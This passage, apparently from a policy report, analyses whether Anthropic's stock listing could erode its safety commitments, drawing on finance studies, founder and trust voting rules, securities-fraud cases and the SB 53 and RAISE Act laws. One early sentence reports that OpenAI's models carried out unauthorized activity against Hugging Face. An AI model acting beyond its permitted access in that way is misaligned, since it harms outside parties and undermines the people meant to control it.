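Altman has suggested that going public now would conflict with safety work. In September he said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had a lot to do on safety, alignment and cooperation with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The day before Anthropic's debut, he called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and urged more caution, TheWrap reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so his remarks are not neutral evidence.

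At the same event, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved 25 percent of its production engineers to security work around August, after its models' unauthorized activity against the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, and soon after listing it announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. Both OpenAI, which is private, and Anthropic, which is listed, gave up engineering time for safety. OpenAI did so after an accident, while Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision.

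### Earnings targets and injuries in other industries

AI developers haven't been publicly traded long enough to show a pattern, so evidence on how market pressure affects safety has to come from other industries. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used US companies' profits, analysts' forecasts and workplace injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to test whether workers were injured more often in years when a company only just met the forecast. Managers had probably pushed hardest to meet it in those years.

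Injury and illness rates were roughly 5 to 15 percent higher at companies that met or narrowly beat the forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. If the usual rate were 4 injuries per 100 workers, the higher rate would be 4.2 to 4.6. The companies that met or narrowly beat the forecasts also gave employees more work and cut spending that managers can reduce quickly, such as training and maintenance. The link was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

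The study is a comparison, not an experiment, so some other feature of those years might explain part of the difference. But the mechanism could easily apply to AI. Safety research and testing are also costs that managers can cut quickly, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, with no insurance premium to reflect it.

Anthropic already has forecasts to meet. Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, expects fourth-quarter revenue of $21.8 billion, according to Infobae. Suppose Anthropic was heading for $21.6 billion, and releasing a finished model on 1 December would add $0.3 billion. Its managers could release the model and narrowly beat the forecast, or test it until January and miss. A delay in pretraining would not affect the quarter's revenue. The pressure that Caskey and Ozel describe should therefore fall mainly on tests and releases near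 the end of a quarter. Anthropic's decision in November is weak evidence of how the company would handle that pressure.

The comparison has limits. Companies count thousands of injuries a year, so managers and regulators can see when safety deteriorates. A catastrophic AI failure might happen once or never, so shortcuts could go unnoticed for years. Shareholders may also tolerate missed forecasts for longer at a fast-growing company than at a mature manufacturer.

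### Companies that leave or join the stock market

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied the opposite change. Private equity firms buy companies to sell them later at a profit, and when they buy a listed company they usually take it off the stock market. The researchers compared injury data from individual workplaces of the purchased companies with data from similar workplaces elsewhere, before and after the purchase.

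Injury rates fell by roughly 11 to 15 percent after buyouts of listed companies, and the decline lasted. They did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private. This difference suggests that leaving the stock market helped. If the decline came only from private equity owners bringing better managers or equipment, workers at the already private companies should have become safer too.

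This doesn't mean that going public makes a company more dangerous by the same amount. Buyers may have chosen listed companies that had more room to improve. A buyout also replaces the owners and usually adds debt, whereas Anthropic kept its managers and raised a lot of cash. Most importantly, private ownership did not keep Anthropic from dropping its general duty to stop.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared US companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and completed it with others that filed but withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would mislead, because companies choose when to list and often do so just after a breakthrough. Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index shortly after each filing as a source of chance variation in which companies withdrew. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it should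 not otherwise affect the quality of its later research relative to similar companies.

The companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but later patents cited their new inventions roughly 40 percent less often. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

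Bernstein's 40 percent figure measures a change in inventions, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a safety policy would weaken. His method is also most informative about companies that would have called off a listing in a bad market. Anthropic went ahead during the worst week for the Nasdaq in years, so it was not one of them.

The departures may be the most relevant part. A policy that relies on managers' judgment also relies on employees who run the tests and are willing to give managers bad news. If a listing makes those employees rich and they leave, safety could suffer without any change to the policy or the prospectus. A loss of inventors could also slow the development of dangerous abilities, so it is unclear whether the overall effect on safety would be good or bad.

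## What holds a listed company to its safety policy

Managers at a listed developer may want to release a model that their safety policy requires them to withhold. They could ignore the policy, replace it openly, or quietly change a few words. The prospectus would not stop them, because a risk factor such as "we may delay a model" discloses that investors could lose money from a delay but gives nobody the right to enforce one.

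The warning mainly protects the company. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says disclosing such risks limits Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Lawsuits over harm from the product are a separate matter. Anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy needs some other power, inside the company or in court.

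### Founders and trustees

People who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market cannot outvote its founders on general shareholder matters. These buyers get Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, owns a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on those matters. Each founder gets one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore decide.

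The founders' 50.1 percent stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, it lapses after a further 450 days, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A supermajority of the founders can also give it up.

Anthropic's founders do not control the whole board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them, while the Class F share decides the election of the other three. The trust's share has no economic value, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

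Neither the founders' share nor the trust's share carries a vote on releasing a model. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make that decision. If the trustees objected, they could replace their four directors, and the new majority could dismiss Amodei or order him to withhold the model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss him itself. Replacing directors would probably take longer than releasing a model, so this power is more useful for preventing another bad decision than for stopping the first.

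The trust can also veto a release that Anthropic justifies mainly by the risk from its rivals' models. But the board could remove that veto from the policy without the trust's consent, as long as it consulted the trust first.

The founders and employees can also act together to overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees have Class E shares for this kind of vote, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Staff worried about a release could therefore protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders. Once the founders' share has lapsed, shareholders would need 85 percent of all Class A shares to take away the trust's seats.

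It is hard to predict whether the trustees would use their power to stop a model. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written before the prospectus became public, argued that a board could stop the next training run only if it answered to something other than the share price, a condition Anthropic's trust meets on paper.

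OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that formal power may not be enough. Its directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, the company's main investor, and from employees who held valuable equity, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients that this could not happen there.

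Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see something similar happening at Anthropic. The listing may have made that more likely, because employees can now watch the value of their shares change during a dispute over a release.

Founder control protects managers from shareholders who want more caution as well as from those who want faster releases. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of Meta but casts about 61 percent of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026. Activists had tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings. In August the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

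Anthropic's founders might be more willing than Zuckerberg to put safety first, but shareholders could not force them to. The Business Times reported that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the share structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on the price.

### What public benefit status permits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can more easily defend a delay because their duties extend beyond shareholders' returns. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

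Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have wide discretion to accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. They could probably justify a six-week delay that reduced the risk of an expensive accident. Public benefit status matters more if the delay protects outsiders and is unlikely to pay for itself.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for striking the balance badly. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but most individual investors could not, and a member of the public endangered by a model could not bring such a claim.

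Shareholders who qualify to sue would still find it hard to win. A court will generally accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something no person of sound judgment would approve. Suppose Anthropic's directors read the test results, hear from the safety staff, and approve a risky release because they think a rival will soon sell something worse. A judge would probably not overrule them. The same deference would protect them if they delayed the model and an investor sued over lost profits.

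### When a safety statement is fraud

Shareholders have more scope to sue if the company misleads them about safety. Buyers suing over a prospectus do not have to prove intent. Claims over later speeches, reports and interviews usually fall under Rule 10b-5, under which investors must show that the speaker made a materially false or misleading statement, knew it was misleading or was reckless about it, and thereby caused their loss.

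Courts have usually rejected claims that a company misled investors when the statement at issue was only a general expression of good values. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned. An investigation prompted by a sexual harassment claim had found that he broke the company's ethics code. Hewlett-Packard had promoted the code heavily after an earlier scandal, so the fund argued that the company had misled investors about its ethics.

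The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It treated the code as aspirational and found that Hewlett-Packard had never claimed that everyone followed it. The court also noted that securities rules require companies to publish information about their ethics codes, so publication alone was unlikely to influence a reasonable investor.

Massey Energy made claims that were easier to check. It reported its accident rates and told investors that its safety record was better than the industry average. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the published rates were too low and that managers put production ahead of safety. A federal court allowed the case to proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later agreed to pay $265 million to settle it.

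In BP's case, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers two weeks after the Massey disaster. BP had told investors about a new system for managing safety across its operations. Shareholders alleged that it had led them to believe the system covered sites like the Deepwater Horizon, when it did not apply to rigs owned by contractors. A federal court in Texas allowed some of these claims to proceed.

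But investors who bought BP shares before the explosion could not sue as a class. Some might have bought the shares even if they had known about the greater danger, so the courts did not accept a single method of calculating everyone's loss. BP's $175 million class settlement in 2016 concerned its statements after the explosion about how much oil was leaking. Investors who sue over a specific safety statement can therefore defeat a motion to dismiss and still have difficulty getting compensation.

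The following invented statements by an AI developer show how these cases might apply:

- "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." This resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, and a court would probably dismiss a claim based on it.
- "We tested every model for dangerous cyber abilities before release." This resembles Massey's accident figures, because the company's records could prove it false.
- "Our safety policy covers models used only by our own staff." This resembles BP's description of its safety system, because investors could check whether the policy really applied to those models.

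### Amodei's pledge on the day of the listing

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the company published a message from Amodei promising that it would not rush to train or release its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", Hindustan Times reported. He added that the models must remain under human control and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

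The pledge is much broader than the duties to delay in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Subject | Listing-day pledge | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | Duties to delay concern highly capable models |
| When the company can proceed | When it is confident that the systems are safe and will remain under human control | Usually when it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it matches its rivals' safety |
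| Effect of competitors | None | Duties depend on evidence about rivals' models or safeguards |
| Procedure for changing it | None | Board approves changes after consulting the trust |

Anthropic can comply with both the pledge and the policy, because the policy also lets it pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. But suppose a careless rival is about to release a highly capable model, and Anthropic is not yet confident that its own is safe. The pledge commits Anthropic to waiting, while the policy would probably leave the decision to its managers.

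The pledge is also vaguer than the policy. Amodei did not specify which tests would give him confidence, or whose confidence counts. The policy has definitions, public risk reports and outside reviewers, so an outsider has more to check. Other parts of his message were closer to Hewlett-Packard's code. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Vows to Prioritize AI Safety Over Commercial Pressure* quotes him contrasting a future in which people pay little attention to safety with one in which they are "obsessed with safety", a contrast that a court would struggle to test.

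The words "we will" make the pledge more definite, but a promise about the future is not fraudulent just because the company later breaks it. Investors would need evidence that Amodei did not mean the pledge on 19 November, or knew of plans that contradicted it. An internal message from that week scheduling a release regardless of what the safety team found would be strong evidence, but a similar message from the following March might show only that managers had changed their minds.

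Repeating the pledge could be riskier for Anthropic than making it. Suppose managers release a model in March despite serious doubts about its safety, because they want to meet a revenue forecast. If Amodei then tells shareholders in April that the company still never gives in to business pressure, he is making a false statement about its present conduct. Investors who bought shares after the April statement would have a much better claim than those who relied on the November pledge.

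The law's usual protection for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, so it might not cover the November statement, which was made the day before the offering closed. Without that protection, investors would still have to prove that Amodei either knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

In October, replying to criticism of Anthropic's changed pledge on halting development, Amodei also wrote that delaying the Mythos models had "likely" cost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. An investor could compare this claim with internal schedules from the time, although the word "likely" makes it partly an opinion. If the claim is accurate, it is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait than the November promise, because the company had already accepted the loss.

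### California's safety law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to have a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer counts as large if it trains the most computationally demanding models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

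*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, choose safeguards, and decide before release whether those safeguards are good enough. It must also cover the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The companies must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it.

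A company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason. A developer that dropped a promise like Anthropic's to define ASL-4 would have to publish an explanation if the promise was in its legal framework and the change was material. But regulators could not do anything if they found the explanation unconvincing.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban expressly covers statements about whether they comply with their framework. An honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban. The state does not have to prove that an investor relied on the statement or lost money, which avoids the problem that prevented the BP investors from suing as a class.

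The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. At the high end of the earlier estimate, a one-month delay would cost the company $3.0 billion, or 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. The fine alone would therefore not deter a company that wanted to break its framework to avoid a delay.

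A public case could cost the company much more than the fine if customers leave or shareholders use the evidence in a lawsuit. The law also protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so internally. These provisions may be more useful than the fine, because outsiders rarely see the test results and arguments that precede a release.

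### Which document the law enforces

California's SB 53 may not apply to the safety policy described to investors in the prospectus. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. If Anthropic broke a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy, it could argue that it had not broken the framework required by law.

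The attorney general could answer that the law defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits this definition. It is unclear which argument would win. The ban on misleading statements is simpler to apply, because it covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general. If Anthropic lied about following the Responsible Scaling Policy, the state could probably bring a case even if the policy was not enforceable.

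A developer must therefore now publish a framework, follow it, and tell the truth about it. It can still choose its own thresholds and how strict its safeguards should be, and it can adopt additional policies that may have no legal force. SB 53 does not require any developer to pause training at a particular level of danger.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy shows how much freedom companies still have to change such policies under SB 53. Anthropic adopted it in February 2026, when the law was already in force. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) complained that Anthropic had replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that documents it.

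### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of its original text with language from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

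| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue the developer | State attorney general | State attorney general |
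| State body | Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules |

The main addition in New York's RAISE Act is a new office that will evaluate large developers. The state attorney general can sue a company that makes false statements or fails to report as required, but the act does not give private citizens a right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

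Neither state designed its law to protect shareholders. Both laws define a catastrophe partly by the amount of property damage, and neither counts a fall in share value as such damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) addresses the loss of equity in a separate section. Investors may still benefit, because they can compare what a company reports to the states with what it tells investors.

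### Whether liability leads to weaker promises

If breaking a promise can lead to a lawsuit or a fine, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less. Consider two invented passages from a safety framework:

"We will not release a model until an outside laboratory confirms that our filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests."

"We consider test results and apply appropriate safeguards before releasing a model."

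An attorney general could use a laboratory report with a figure of 97 percent to prove that the company broke the first promise, while the second would be very hard to break. A company that made the first promise would therefore take on more legal risk than a less careful rival that made the second, even if the first company's models were safer. Anthropic's use of a separate compliance document may already reflect this concern, since it lets Anthropic experiment with ambitious goals elsewhere.

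The duty to publish limits how much a company can withhold. Before SB 53, a developer could respond to legal risk by publishing nothing. Now it must describe its thresholds and safeguards, and a framework that left out a required subject would break the law. Rivals, journalists and customers can compare the documents, so a company that writes only in vague terms may at least look worse than the others.

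This minimum is still low, because it specifies the subjects a framework must address but little about how strict the policy must be. A company could satisfy much of it by clearly describing a weak policy. Hewlett-Packard's case suggests that a developer could also argue that investors learn little from a document it must publish by law. That argument is weaker under SB 53, which also requires the company to do what the document describes.

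New York may be able to raise the minimum. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the new office will have the power to write rules. If those rules required developers to state their thresholds and test results precisely, a company could no longer avoid liability by using words such as "appropriate". Cautious lawyers would have little reason to change the second passage if the rules required only another general description.
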